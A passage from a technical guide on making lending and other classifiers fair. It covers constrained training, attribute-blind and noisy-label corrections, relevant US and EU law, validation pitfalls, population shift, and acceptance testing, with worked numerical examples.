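| Communities and Crime | 3 | 17.3% | 19.9% | 2.2 points | none |
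| Communities and Crime | 4 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 0.1 points | none |
| Business matching | 3 | 22.2% | 22.1% | 7.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Business matching | 4 | 23.2% | 26.7% | 4.2 points | 4.1 points |

On the first three datasets, the violations shrank but the models made more errors. Much of this increase may come from training on half as much data rather than from better enforcement of the constraints. On COMPAS, Algorithm 3's training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while its test error rose, which suggests that the network overfitted its smaller training set. The experiment did not include an unconstrained network trained on the same half, which would have separated the two causes. A lender with far more than COMPAS's 4,110 training records would probably lose less accuracy.

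Google's business data, used to predict whether two descriptions refer to the same business, had 19 constraints, including one for each of 16 countries. The validation half contained about 5,800 pairs, so some countries may have had few matching pairs. With Algorithm 3, using separate data reduced the difference between the violations in fitting and in testing from 4.7 to 3.2 points. But the two-dataset version violated a constraint by 4.0 points on its validation data, compared with 2.6 for the single-dataset version in fitting, so their violations in testing were almost equal. A separate dataset helps only if the model can satisfy the constraints on it and each constraint covers enough examples.

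### When to use the game instead of a correction

A lender that knows everyone's group should use a correction to reach equalized odds, equal opportunity or demographic parity between a few separate groups. A correction needs less data, is easy to refit, and has a guarantee that holds for the version used in practice. The game requires retraining the model whenever the lender changes a limit, and it usually produces a random mixture of models.

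The game is more attractive when groups overlap. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 separate groups, and a correction for equalized odds would need held-out data for both true outcomes in each group, or 64 cells in all. The game can instead constrain the ten broad groups, such as all women or everyone over 40, each of which contains many more people. This is a weaker form of fairness, because the limits can hold for women and for Black applicants but fail for Black women. The game also suits goals that combine several kinds of limit, and models that are not allowed to use the group attribute as an input.

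The game, like other constrained training, is a poor way to limit the error rates of a network that can memorize its training set, because the constraint player then has little influence on the model.

More recent work supports adjusting the penalty weights during training over fixing them in advance. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, reuses data and a model from earlier work by Cotter. It requires the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. No fixed penalty in its sweep reached this target without overshooting, while adjustable weights did so for a wide range of step sizes. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, raising a fixed penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the violation on validation data from 0.030 to 0.001 but increased the loss from 0.475 to 0.512. A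 lender using fixed penalties has to find suitable values by trial and error.

One algorithm in that benchmark, Stochastic Ghost, takes a training dataset and a constraint dataset as separate inputs, so a lender could use it for a two-dataset scheme. The lender would have to make sure that no record appears in both.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) enforces one type of fairness goal on new data. Its final network layer changes each batch of predictions as little as possible while keeping the two groups' averages within 0.05 of each other. Training the network with this layer typically gave results 2% to 5% better than making the same adjustment after training. The 0.05 limit holds for every batch because it depends only on predictions and group membership, which the lender knows when it decides. The approach can't enforce equalized odds,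 because the lender doesn't yet know who will repay. It also makes each applicant's result depend on who else is in the batch.

A lender that chooses the game should start with Algorithm 3 and treat it as a heuristic. It should also train an unconstrained model on the same training half, to measure how much the split itself reduces accuracy. Since the grid argument does not cover Algorithm 3, the lender has to use a test set that neither player has used to check that the finished model meets its limits.

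## When group membership is missing, noisy or may not be used

The standard correction requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time. In the United States, a lender that set a threshold of 0.55 for women and 0.5 for men, as in the earlier example, would break the law. Other organizations are allowed to use the group attribute but don't have it, or have it only for people who chose to disclose it.

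### What the law allows

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise changing the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", which meant scoring people on an aptitude test relative to others of their own race. An employer therefore can't use separate thresholds for men and women, even to equalize their error rates.

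Employers can also be liable for a test that treats everyone alike but excludes one group disproportionately, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection (eCFR), such a test is discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, reports that an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact.

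Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids consumer lenders to consider sex, race and certain other characteristics when they evaluate creditworthiness. It also used to recognize disparate impact through its "effects test". According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed that test and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability.

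The rule also narrowed an exception for special purpose credit programs, which serve groups that lenders have underserved. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The new provisions took effect in July 2026 and are being challenged in court. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will continue until January 12, 2027.

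These bans concern how an employer or lender treats applicants. Using group labels from past records to fit a correction, then applying one rule to everybody, is different, and its legal status in the US is less clear. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because of the race of those who passed, unless it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. That reasoning favours using group labels to fit a correction over using them to decide individual cases, but the case concerned an exam rather than an algorithm.

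A US lender may not have the group labels needed to fit the correction, because Regulation B generally forbids asking applicants about their sex or race. It makes exceptions for mortgage monitoring and for tests of the lender's own compliance.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. A provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. It must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions suit using ethnicity to fit a correction much better than reading it for every new applicant.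 Sex and age are not on the Act's list of sensitive data, so using them doesn't require this permission, but equality law still limits how a lender may treat men and women. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to more AI systems and to organizations that use them, so a lender should check the current text.

### Predicting the group instead of reading it

An attribute-blind correction needs group labels only for fitting. When it decides, it relies on a second model that estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, based on the same features as the credit score. For demographic parity, the rule of Xian and Zhao approves an applicant with features x if

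score ≥ P(man | x) · t_men + P(woman | x) · t_women

where t_men and t_women are fitted thresholds. The threshold for each applicant is therefore a weighted average. In the general form, which also covers several outcomes and equalized odds, the rule chooses the outcome y with the lowest value of

risk of choosing y + sum over groups k of [ P(group k | x) · w(y, k) ]

where the risk is usually the probability that y is wrong, and the weights w come from a linear program. For equalized odds, the "groups" are the cells, so the second model must predict sex and repayment together.

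Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach a similar rule by asking which of the first model's decisions to reverse. A good candidate for reversal does a lot to narrow the gap and adds few errors. For demographic parity, they calculate

bias score = ± [ P(man | x) / P(man) − P(woman | x) / P(woman) ] / ( 2 · P(first decision is right | x) − 1 )

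with a plus sign for approvals and a minus sign for refusals. The numerator measures how much a reversal helps, and the denominator is the expected number of extra errors. If the first decision has a 60% chance of being right, for instance, reversing 100 such decisions adds 20 errors on average. When men have the higher approval rate, the lender reverses every decision with a bias score above a cutoff t, which is the only number it has to fit.

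Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the first model's scores are the true repayment probabilities. The last two columns use t_men = 0.7 and t_women = 0.3.

| Score | Men | Women | First decision | Bias score | Threshold | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 450 | 300 | Approve | 0.5 | 0.54 | Approve |
| 0.60 | 200 | 50 | Approve | 6 | 0.62 | Refuse |
| 0.44 | 50 | 200 | Refuse | 10 | 0.38 | Approve |
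| 0.20 | 300 | 450 | Refuse | 0.67 | 0.46 | Refuse |

The first model approves 65% of men and 35% of women. A bias-score cutoff of t = 5 reverses the decisions in the two middle rows, after which the lender approves 50% of each group. The weighted thresholds give the same decisions. With equal numbers of men and women, the two methods produce the same family of rules, because a cutoff of t corresponds to group thresholds of 0.5 + 1/t and 0.5 − 1/t.

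The reversals add 30 errors among the applicants who score 0.44 and 50 among those who score 0.60, which raises the error rate by four percentage points. A lender that could use each applicant's sex could approve the 200 women who score 0.44, but not the men, and refuse a random half of the 200 men who score 0.60. This would make both approval rates 55% and add only 44 errors. The attribute-blind rule adds nearly twice as many because it also approves 50 men and refuses 50 women, which widens the gap in approval rates that it is meant to close.

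Those 50 women have good reason to object. Each loses a loan because her features are more common among men, while men with lower scores get loans because their features are more common among women. The rule also comes closer to what the law forbids as the group predictor improves. Chen and colleagues note that if the features completely reveal the group, their rule becomes ordinary group thresholds. A court might reject a score adjustment based on an applicant's estimated sex even if nobody recorded the actual one.

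### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

For equal opportunity, the bias score uses the probability of being a man who would repay, divided by the share of such men among all applicants, and likewise for women. The lender again fits one cutoff. Equalized odds needs two bias scores, s₀ for defaulters and s₁ for repayers, and the rule reverses a decision when

a₀ · s₀ + a₁ · s₁ > 1

To fit a₀ and a₁, Chen and colleagues plot a sample of validation records by their two scores and try the line through every pair of points. They keep the most accurate rule whose gap is within the limit. With 3,000 points, that means about 4.5 million lines.

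They tested this on six tasks with CelebA photographs, using one network to predict both the label and the group. When the gap was limited to five percentage points, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.8 points. The table shows four of the tasks, with gaps in percentage points.

| Label and group attribute | Accuracy and gap before | Attribute-blind correction | Hardt and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
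| Big nose, gender | 84.1%, 44.9 | 83.3%, 4.3 | 78.2%, 0.5 |
| Bags under eyes, gender | 85.2%, 19.0 | 84.7%, 5.6 | 80.2%, 1.7 |
| Attractive, gender | 81.9%, 23.8 | 80.1%, 2.2 | 71.7%, 3.8 |
| Attractive, age | 82.0%, 24.7 | 78.2%, 6.6 | 71.4%, 3.4 |

With good scores, knowing the real group can only help, so this result doesn't mean that ignoring the group improves accuracy. Hardt and colleagues' correction enforced exact equality, the same flaw that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier comparisons, and it may have reversed hard labels. When Xian and Zhao compared models with and without access to the group, access generally made the predictions more accurate and in most cases let the correction reach a smaller gap.

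Chen and colleagues' method did less well on COMPAS, where the validation set had only 1,056 people. The demographic parity differences on the test set were far from the limits the researchers had set.

### When the group predictor is wrong

The damage from a poor group predictor depends on how the lender fits the correction. Chen and colleagues use a validation set with recorded groups and outcomes, so they measure the real gap even when the predictor is wrong. They prove that if the estimated probabilities are off by ε on average, the loss in accuracy grows with √ε, but the gap still exceeds its limit only by sampling error.

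For demographic parity, we can adapt the earlier argument based on the DKW inequality to estimate how much data is needed. As the cutoff changes, some applicants gain loans and others lose them, and the sampling errors for these two sets of applicants can add up. The margin is therefore at most double that of ordinary group thresholds, so achieving the same margin takes at most four times as much data. A margin of g takes about 35/g² people per group, or 14,000 for a margin of 0.05. This holds however complex the two models are, provided the lender freezes both before using the validation set.

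Xian and Zhao's method needs only unlabelled applicants for the final fit, because it treats the predicted probabilities as correct. The fairness guarantee then depends on the group predictor. If the fitted rule allows a gap of α according to the predictions, the true gap can be as large as

α + 2 · (average error in the predicted probability of a group) / (share of that group)

taking the worst group. For demographic parity with equal groups, an average error of five percentage points adds up to 0.20. For equalized odds, an error of just one point in a cell with 5% of applicants adds up to 0.40. A tight limit makes accuracy more sensitive to these errors too.

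The guarantee holds even if the predictor is wrong about individuals, as long as it is multicalibrated, as in the earlier result about scores. Here, that means its predictions match the true group shares among people with the same score and the same predicted probabilities. Xian and Zhao use labelled data to bring the predictor closer to multicalibration. In their experiments, calibration often reduced the gap, improved accuracy or did both, though not consistently. But once a lender has labelled data, it can also measure the real gap directly, as Chen and colleagues do.

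An attribute-blind correction also needs the applicants' features, and an organization that buys scores from a vendor may not be able to match those features to the vendor's model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Five of the six corrections they tried used the scores together with group labels, and the sixth trained substitute models on the college's own data. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the implementations assumed that smaller groups were disadvantaged.

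FRAPPÉ, from the previous section, also makes predictions without using group membership. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) proposes a similar correction that is also designed to change as few of the original predictions as possible.

### Randomized group labels

Some people might be willing to reveal their group if nobody could be sure the answer was true. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) adapts the two-stage method to this case. Each person's device reports the true group with a known probability π and a false one otherwise. With two groups and π = 0.75, a report of "woman" is three times as likely from a woman as from a man, which limits what anyone can infer about an individual.

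The gap looks much smaller when it is measured using reported gender. Suppose 18,000 men and 2,000 women would repay, and the first model approves 70% of these men and 85% of these women. On average, 6,000 of these 20,000 people report being women, but 4,500 of the 6,000 are men. The model approves 4,425 of the reported women (73.8%) and 9,875 of the 14,000 reported men (70.5%), so the measured gap is 3.2 points, while the true gap is 15 points.

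Because the lender knows π, it can undo the mixing:

true number in a group = [ π · (number reported in it) − (1 − π) · (number reported in the other) ] / (2π − 1)

For women who would repay, this gives (0.75 × 6,000 − 0.25 × 14,000) / 0.5 = 2,000. The same formula applied to approvals gives (0.75 × 4,425 − 0.25 × 9,875) / 0.5 = 1,700, which recovers the true rate of 1,700/2,000 = 85%. With more than two groups, the lender solves a system of linear equations instead.

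Mozannar and colleagues first train a model that doesn't take the group as an input, under a fairness constraint based on the reported groups. If such a model has exactly equal rates across the reported groups, it also has equal rates across the true ones. But any remaining gap is larger between the true groups than between the reported ones.

The second stage corrects the model on fresh data, and the corrected rule uses each applicant's reported group, so equal rates across reported groups no longer imply equal rates across true groups. The linear program therefore has to use the recovered rates and allow for the chance that a report is false. If the lender approves a share u of reported men of some kind and a share v of reported women of the same kind, a true man of that kind gets a loan with probability πu + (1 − π)v.

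The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with its four equal cells and with reports that are true 75% of the time.

| Hard-label correction | True gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 20.0% |
| Fitted and applied with true groups | 0 | 23.9% |
| Fitted and applied with reported groups, taken at face value | 0.105 | 22.1% |
| Mozannar and colleagues' correction | 0 | 26.9% |

A lender that treated the reported groups as correct would measure a gap of zero after its correction, but would have removed less than a third of the true gap. The proper correction has to reverse more decisions, because a quarter of its changes go to the wrong group. It reverses 23% of refusals among reported men and 23% of approvals among reported women, compared with 13% when the lender knows the true groups.

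The noise also increases the amount of data needed. In this balanced example, undoing the mixing multiplies the sampling error by up to 1/(2π − 1), so the lender needs 1/(2π − 1)² times as many people for the same margin. That is four times as many when 75% of reports are true and 25 times when 60% are. The problem is worse for small groups, because most of the people who report belonging to them may be from the larger group.

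Mozannar and colleagues proved that the gap after correction is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

8 · G · C² / P² · √( ln(64/δ) / (2n) )

where G is the number of groups, P the share of the smallest cell, and n the total number of records. C measures the noise, and for two groups it equals π/(2π − 1). As in the original theorem, the complexity of the first model does not appear.

The bound is very loose, though. With 100,000 records in four equal cells, π = 0.75 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 3.4, but no gap can exceed 1. With half of those records in the validation set and the cell sizes treated as known, the calculation for the balanced example gives a margin of 0.057.

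In an experiment on the Adult income data, the two-stage model had a smaller gap than the first stage alone at every level of privacy, but it was less accurate. Randomized reports protect privacy, but they don't solve the legal problem, because the lender would still treat people differently based on their reported sex.

### Missing and mistaken labels

When only some people disclose their group, the lender can train on everybody and use those who disclosed to enforce fairness. Whether this works depends on why people disclose. Mozannar and colleagues show that the rates measured for equalized odds remain correct if disclosure depends only on a person's group and outcome. For example, women who repaid may disclose more often than women who defaulted, but those who disclose are still a fair sample of each. Women's overall approval rate would be measured wrongly, so the same data could mislead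 a lender that wants demographic parity. If disclosure depends on features such as income, the measurements for both criteria can be wrong.

Group labels can also be wrong by accident, for example in old records. Suppose the lender in the worked example fits its correction on records in which a random 25% of the labels are wrong, but knows each new applicant's true group. The correction then reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.070, compared with 0.105 when the labels are also wrong at decision time. For this case, Pranjal Awasthi, Matthäus Kleindessner and Jamie Morgenstern found conditions on the errors that guarantee a correction fitted with wrong labels will reduce the gap.

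The lender can recover the true rates only if it knows how often labels are wrong and if the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions within each cell. Labels guessed from surnames and addresses, a common substitute for recorded race in the US, may well violate the second condition. If the guessing method tends to label Black residents of wealthy areas as white, and the model tends to approve people from those areas, the errors are correlated with the approvals.

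Using group probabilities instead of a single guess helps, but the probabilities must account for the outcome. Suppose women are half of the applicants with certain features but 70% of those who repay. A lender that gives each repayer with these features a 50% probability of being a woman will get the women's true positive rate wrong. Mozannar and colleagues show that weighting each person by P(A = a | x, y), the probability of the group given both features and outcome, gives the correct rates in a large enough sample. The lender needs some records with true groups to estimate those probabilities, and can also use these records to check the result.

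## Mistakes that void the guarantee, final testing and refitting

The fairness guarantee holds only if the correction has few parameters and is fitted on data that had no influence on the first model and comes from people who resemble future applicants. When a developer breaks one of these conditions, results on the validation set usually still look good, and the unfairness appears only among new applicants.

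### Adjusting the whole model on held-out data

A developer might use the validation set to adjust the whole model until the gap disappears, instead of fitting a few numbers. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They trained it on 80% of 223,413 images and added a penalty for treating men and women differently, which they computed on the other 20%. They used AUC to measure how well the network ranked patients of each sex, and the table gives the difference between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

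| Penalty on the held-out images | Training | Held-out images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal average loss | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Unequal error rates | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Unequal rates of positive predictions | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

All three penalties increased the difference in AUC between the sexes on the test set. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, but the test set had only 234 images. If each sex had about 25 sick and 90 healthy patients, two groups with the same true AUC of 0.8 would differ by about 0.06 on average by chance. The penalties were also poor proxies for the difference in AUC, which rose slightly even on the held-out images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that overfitting was the reason the penalties didn't help.

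The same researchers also trained face recognition networks with a penalty on held-out photographs. They write that fairness in testing got worse in every such case, but in their own results the weakest penalty reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 4.8 to 4.3 points. A stronger penalty raised it to 6.0.

*Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) provides better evidence. The researchers used the same held-out X-rays to fit an equalized odds correction and several methods that change the network itself, including adversarial fine-tuning from *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020). The table gives the results for one network that detects pneumonia. The difference is in true positive rates between white and Hispanic patients, averaged over 20 random splits. Balanced accuracy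 gives sick and healthy patients equal weight.

| Method | Difference, 930 validation images | Difference, new patients | Balanced accuracy, validation | Balanced accuracy, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.14 | 74% | 73% |
| Equalized odds correction | 0.00 | 0.01 | 71% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning the network | 0.00 | 0.11 | 73% | 73% |
| Removing parts of the network | 0.00 | 0.11 | 71% | 70% |
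| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.14 | 100% | 71% |

Every method removed the difference on the validation images, but only the correction removed it for new patients. Adversarial fine-tuning reached 100% balanced accuracy on the validation images, which suggests that the network memorized them.

The correction had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only one of these methods that used each patient's ethnicity at decision time. But the other methods had brought the difference to zero on the validation images without that information, and most of the difference came back among new patients. The correction's 0.01 is also an average in which positive and negative differences cancel out. In a single split, its difference was typically about five points in either direction, roughly as expected from sampling error with cells of 230 to 280 images.

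Adjusting the whole network can work. With 3,368 validation images, fine-tuning reduced an already small difference between men and women from 0.05 to 0.01 or less for new patients. On intensive-care records with 7,199 validation patients, fine-tuning a small network of about 13,000 parameters reduced differences in true positive rates to 0.02 or less and kept balanced accuracy at 75%. The equalized odds correction achieved similarly small differences, but its balanced accuracy was only 57%. It also had to equalize false positive rates, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

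With this mistake, the gap is close to zero on the validation set but returns on the test set. Having too few people per cell can have the same effect even with a proper correction, as in Putzel and Lee's experiments. A developer who sees this pattern should use fewer parameters or collect more data.

### Using the validation set twice

Suppose the lender trains 1,000 models, compares them on the validation set, keeps the best one and fits its correction on the same set. The lender might have picked any of the 1,000, so the bound has to cover them all. The chance that at least one of their 4,000 measured rates is off by more than t is at most 8,000 exp(−2mt²), where m is again the number of people per cell. At 95% confidence, this gives

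margin = 2t = 2 √( ln(8,000 / 0.05) / (2m) )

With 2,000 people in each cell, the margin grows from 0.071 to 0.109.

| Models compared on the validation set | Margin with 2,000 people per cell | People per cell for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 4,060 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 6,460 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 9,590 |
| 1 million | 0.137 | 15,110 |

Cruz and Hardt reused their validation sets in this way. This probably did little harm on the census data, where those sets had more than 100,000 people, and any serious overfitting would have shown up on the separate test sets.

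Early stopping is a less obvious form of the same mistake. A developer saves a copy of the network after each pass through the training data and keeps the copy with the lowest validation error. With 20 passes, the developer has compared 20 models. Some training schedules also slow learning whenever the validation error stops improving, so the validation set affects the training itself. If the schedule can slow learning or leave it unchanged after each pass, 20 passes could lead to about a million different models (the last row of the table).

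These bounds describe the worst case. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used the same validation set to decide when to stop training their X-ray networks, with little visible effect. Before any correction, the pneumonia networks' differences in true positive rates were almost the same on the validation images as for new patients, and balanced accuracy was only one or two points lower for new patients.

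A lender can look for this mistake by comparing the uncorrected model's rates on the validation and test sets. If the validation set had no influence on the model, the rates should differ only by chance. With a rate near 80% and 2,000 people per cell in each set, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 2.5 percentage points only about 5% of the time. To fix the mistake, the lender can set aside part of the training data as a tuning set and use it to choose models and settings and to decide when to stop training.

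The lender can safely refit the correction on the same validation set with a different tolerance or different costs, because the original bound covers every possible correction of a frozen model. Retraining the first model after seeing its gap on the validation set voids the guarantee, because each new model then depends on earlier results. A valid bound would have to count every model the lender might have trained, not just the ones it did.

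The validation set also isn't fresh if it contains people from the training set. Cherepanova and colleagues changed a face recognition network's training to help it tell women apart. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never seen. A lender whose customers often take out several loans should therefore split its records by borrower rather than by loan, as Marcinkevičs and colleagues split theirs by patient.

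### Harm to groups the correction ignores

Making error rates more equal between men and women can widen the gaps between other groups. In the worked example, suppose 80% of the men who would repay are under 40 and 80% of the women who would repay are 40 or over. Within each sex, the first model approves younger repayers ten percentage points more often than older ones. The table shows what the label correction does.

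| People who would repay | Approved by the first model | Approved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 72% | 75.7% |
| Men 40 or over | 62% | 67.0% |
| Women under 40 | 93% | 80.9% |
| Women 40 or over | 83% | 72.2% |
| Everyone under 40 | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Everyone 40 or over | 78.8% | 71.1% |

The first model is lenient with women and strict with older people. Most of the older repayers are women, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Once the correction removes the leniency toward women, the difference between age groups grows from 2.6 to 5.6 points and now disadvantages older people.

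Within each sex, the age difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.7. A label correction cannot widen differences within a group, because it multiplies them by p(1, a) − p(0, a), which lies between −1 and 1. Group thresholds on a score can widen these differences. For example, raising the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 would mainly affect older women if many of them have scores in that range.

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this kind of harm occurs. The study applied 11 fairness methods to one attribute, such as sex, and checked how fairness changed on another, such as race. On average, the methods made the second attribute less fair in 57.5% of 120 combinations of task, model and fairness measure. The equalized odds correction did so in 22.5%, the lowest share of any method, and its effect was large in 3.3%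 of the combinations. One reason may be that a label correction cannot widen differences within a group.

Reject option classification reduced fairness for the second attribute in 85% of cases. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that white women and non-white men often have borderline scores, because each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. A method that favours women in borderline cases therefore tends to help white women at the expense of non-white men, which increases the racial difference.

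Adjusting a whole network can also harm other groups. In one of Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray experiments, a penalty during training reduced the AUC gap between the sexes for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but the gaps between age groups grew. The small test set makes this result uncertain too. Their attempt to improve face recognition for women lowered accuracy on a separate set of photographs by 2.6 points for Indian faces and 4.6 points for Asian faces, the group on which the original network was already least accurate.

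To detect such harm, the lender should compare error rates before and after the correction for every group it has data on, including those the correction doesn't use. If one of them is worse off, the lender can fit the correction to combined groups, such as older women. Two sexes and two age bands make eight cells, and a margin of 0.05 then requires about 4,600 people per cell, or 37,000 in total, compared with 16,240 for sex alone. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied the equalized odds correction using both attributes, it reduced the largest difference between combined groups in 85% of cases.

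### When the population changes

A correction that works in one year or region may fail in another, depending on what has changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies changes in how common the outcome is within each group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier keeps its true and false positive rates as long as the features of the people in each cell stay the same. If fewer women repay, the cell of women who repay shrinks and the cell of women who default grows, but the approval rate within each cell doesn't change, so equalized odds still holds.

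Demographic parity does not have this protection, because a group's approval rate depends on how many of its members repay:

approval rate = share who repay · TPR + share who default · FPR

After the label correction in the worked example, both groups have a true positive rate of 73.9% and a false positive rate of 21.7%. Half of each group repays, so the lender approves 47.8% of both. If the share of women who repay falls to 40%, the gap in error rates stays at zero, but the lender approves only 42.6% of women. The share of approved applicants who repay (positive predictive value) is then 69% for women and 77% for men.

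The assumption of stable features is plausible for a disease that becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. Asiaee and Aryan also give loan defaults as an example, but the assumption is more doubtful there. In a recession, people who would normally have repaid may lose their jobs and default. These new defaulters look more like repayers than the old ones did, so the model approves a larger share of defaulters and the false positive rate rises. If it rises more for men than for women, equalized odds fails.

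Equalized odds can also fail when the mix of applicants changes, even if each kind of applicant is as likely to repay as before. Suppose half of the men who apply have steady jobs and half are students. The lender approves the men with steady jobs, 90% of whom repay, and refuses the students, 50% of whom would repay. Its true positive rate for men is 0.45/0.70, or 64%. After an advertising campaign, students make up 75% of the men who apply, and the rate falls to 0.225/0.60, or 37.5%. If the women's rate stays at 64%, the two rates now differ by about 27 points, even though the lender hasn't changed its rule.

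Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) studied such changes in *Retiring Adult*, using US census data from all 50 states and Puerto Rico between 2014 and 2018. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on another, accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse, and they describe the results as generally unpredictable. Over time, fairness measures were more stable than accuracy, with or without a fairness method, but the data cover only five years, all before the pandemic.

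*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much fairness can change when the population changes. It compares these limits with how much fairness changes when group thresholds from one state are reused in another, or thresholds from 2014 are reused in 2018.

States also differ in how much data they have on each group. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) lists census samples for predicting income. Black people make up 23% of the Georgia sample but only 0.56% of the Idaho sample, or about 48 of 8,564 people. That is far too few to fit a correction for Black residents of Idaho, and the results from other states suggest that using one fitted in Georgia would be risky.

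The lender can look for changes before it knows who repaid. If only the repayment rates have changed, the distribution of each group's new scores should be some mix of the old distributions for its repayers and its defaulters. If no mix fits, something else has changed, and the old error rates may be wrong. But a good fit doesn't prove that nothing else has changed, so the lender still has to check the error rates once outcomes arrive.

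### An acceptance test

Before deploying the system, the lender should run one final test on people it has not used for anything else:

1. **Draw the test set.** Use recent applicants, split by borrower, with enough people in each cell for the margin it wants.
2. **Write down the pass marks.** Set the largest acceptable gap and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before looking at any results.
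3. **Run the software that will make the real decisions.** Process applicants as they will arrive in practice. A test on one large batch would miss the rounding problem in AIF360.
4. **Report every cell.** Give the rate before and after the correction, with a confidence interval.

The table shows how the results might look for the label correction, with 2,000 people in each cell.

| Cell | Approved by the first model | Approved after correction | 95% interval after correction |
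|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repay | 69.8% | 73.4% | 71.4% to 75.3% |
| Women who repay | 85.5% | 75.1% | 73.2% to 76.9% |
| Men who default | 10.3% | 22.6% | 20.8% to 24.5% |
| Women who default | 24.5% | 20.9% | 19.2% to 22.7% |

The measured gap falls from 0.157 to 0.017. Based on joint 95% confidence intervals for the two differences in rates, the true gap is no more than 0.048, so the system passes if the limit is 0.05. The error rate rises from 19.9% to 23.8%, an increase of 3.9 points with a margin of about 0.6. The lender can also see that narrowing the gap harms women who would repay, whose approval rate falls by more than ten points.

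For cells with few people or rates near 0 or 1, the lender should use intervals designed for such cases. Ding and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals for accuracy and Newcombe intervals for differences between groups. For the earlier model that approves all 30 women who repaid, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 88% to 100%.

If the system fails, the lender cannot adjust it and test it again on the same people, because the test set would then become another validation set. The lender can add those people to the validation set but needs a new test set for the next attempt.

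### When to refit

The lender should refit the correction whenever the first model changes, such as after a vendor update, because the fitted probabilities or thresholds apply only to the old outputs. While the model stays the same, the lender should check the gap at fixed intervals. Woodworth and colleagues note that refitting does not require retraining the model.

A single quarterly check may not have enough data to show whether the true gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. With 500 people per cell each quarter, the measured difference in true positive rates has a margin of error of about 0.054. To conclude that the true gap exceeds 0.05, while limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5% over four quarters, the lender would have to measure a gap of about 0.126. Waiting for a gap that large would delay the response too long. Because refitting takes little work, a measured gap above the tolerance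 is reason enough to prepare a new correction, using several quarters of data if one quarter has too little. The lender should deploy it only if it passes the acceptance test.

Each refit also adds another chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. To be 95% confident that four corrections in a row all stay within the margin, with 2,000 new people per cell each time, the lender needs a margin of 0.080, compared with 0.071 for a single correction.

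New outcomes may be hard to obtain, because a lender learns only whether the people it approved repay. It can learn about the others by approving a small share of them at random. If it approves 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each person approved this way counts as 50 when it calculates the error rates. Some of these people will default, and the heavy weights make the estimates less precise. The label correction in the worked example already provides such data on men, because it approves 3/23 of those the first model refuses. It never approves a woman whom the first model refuses, so the lender would need to add a small lottery for women before it could refit the correction.
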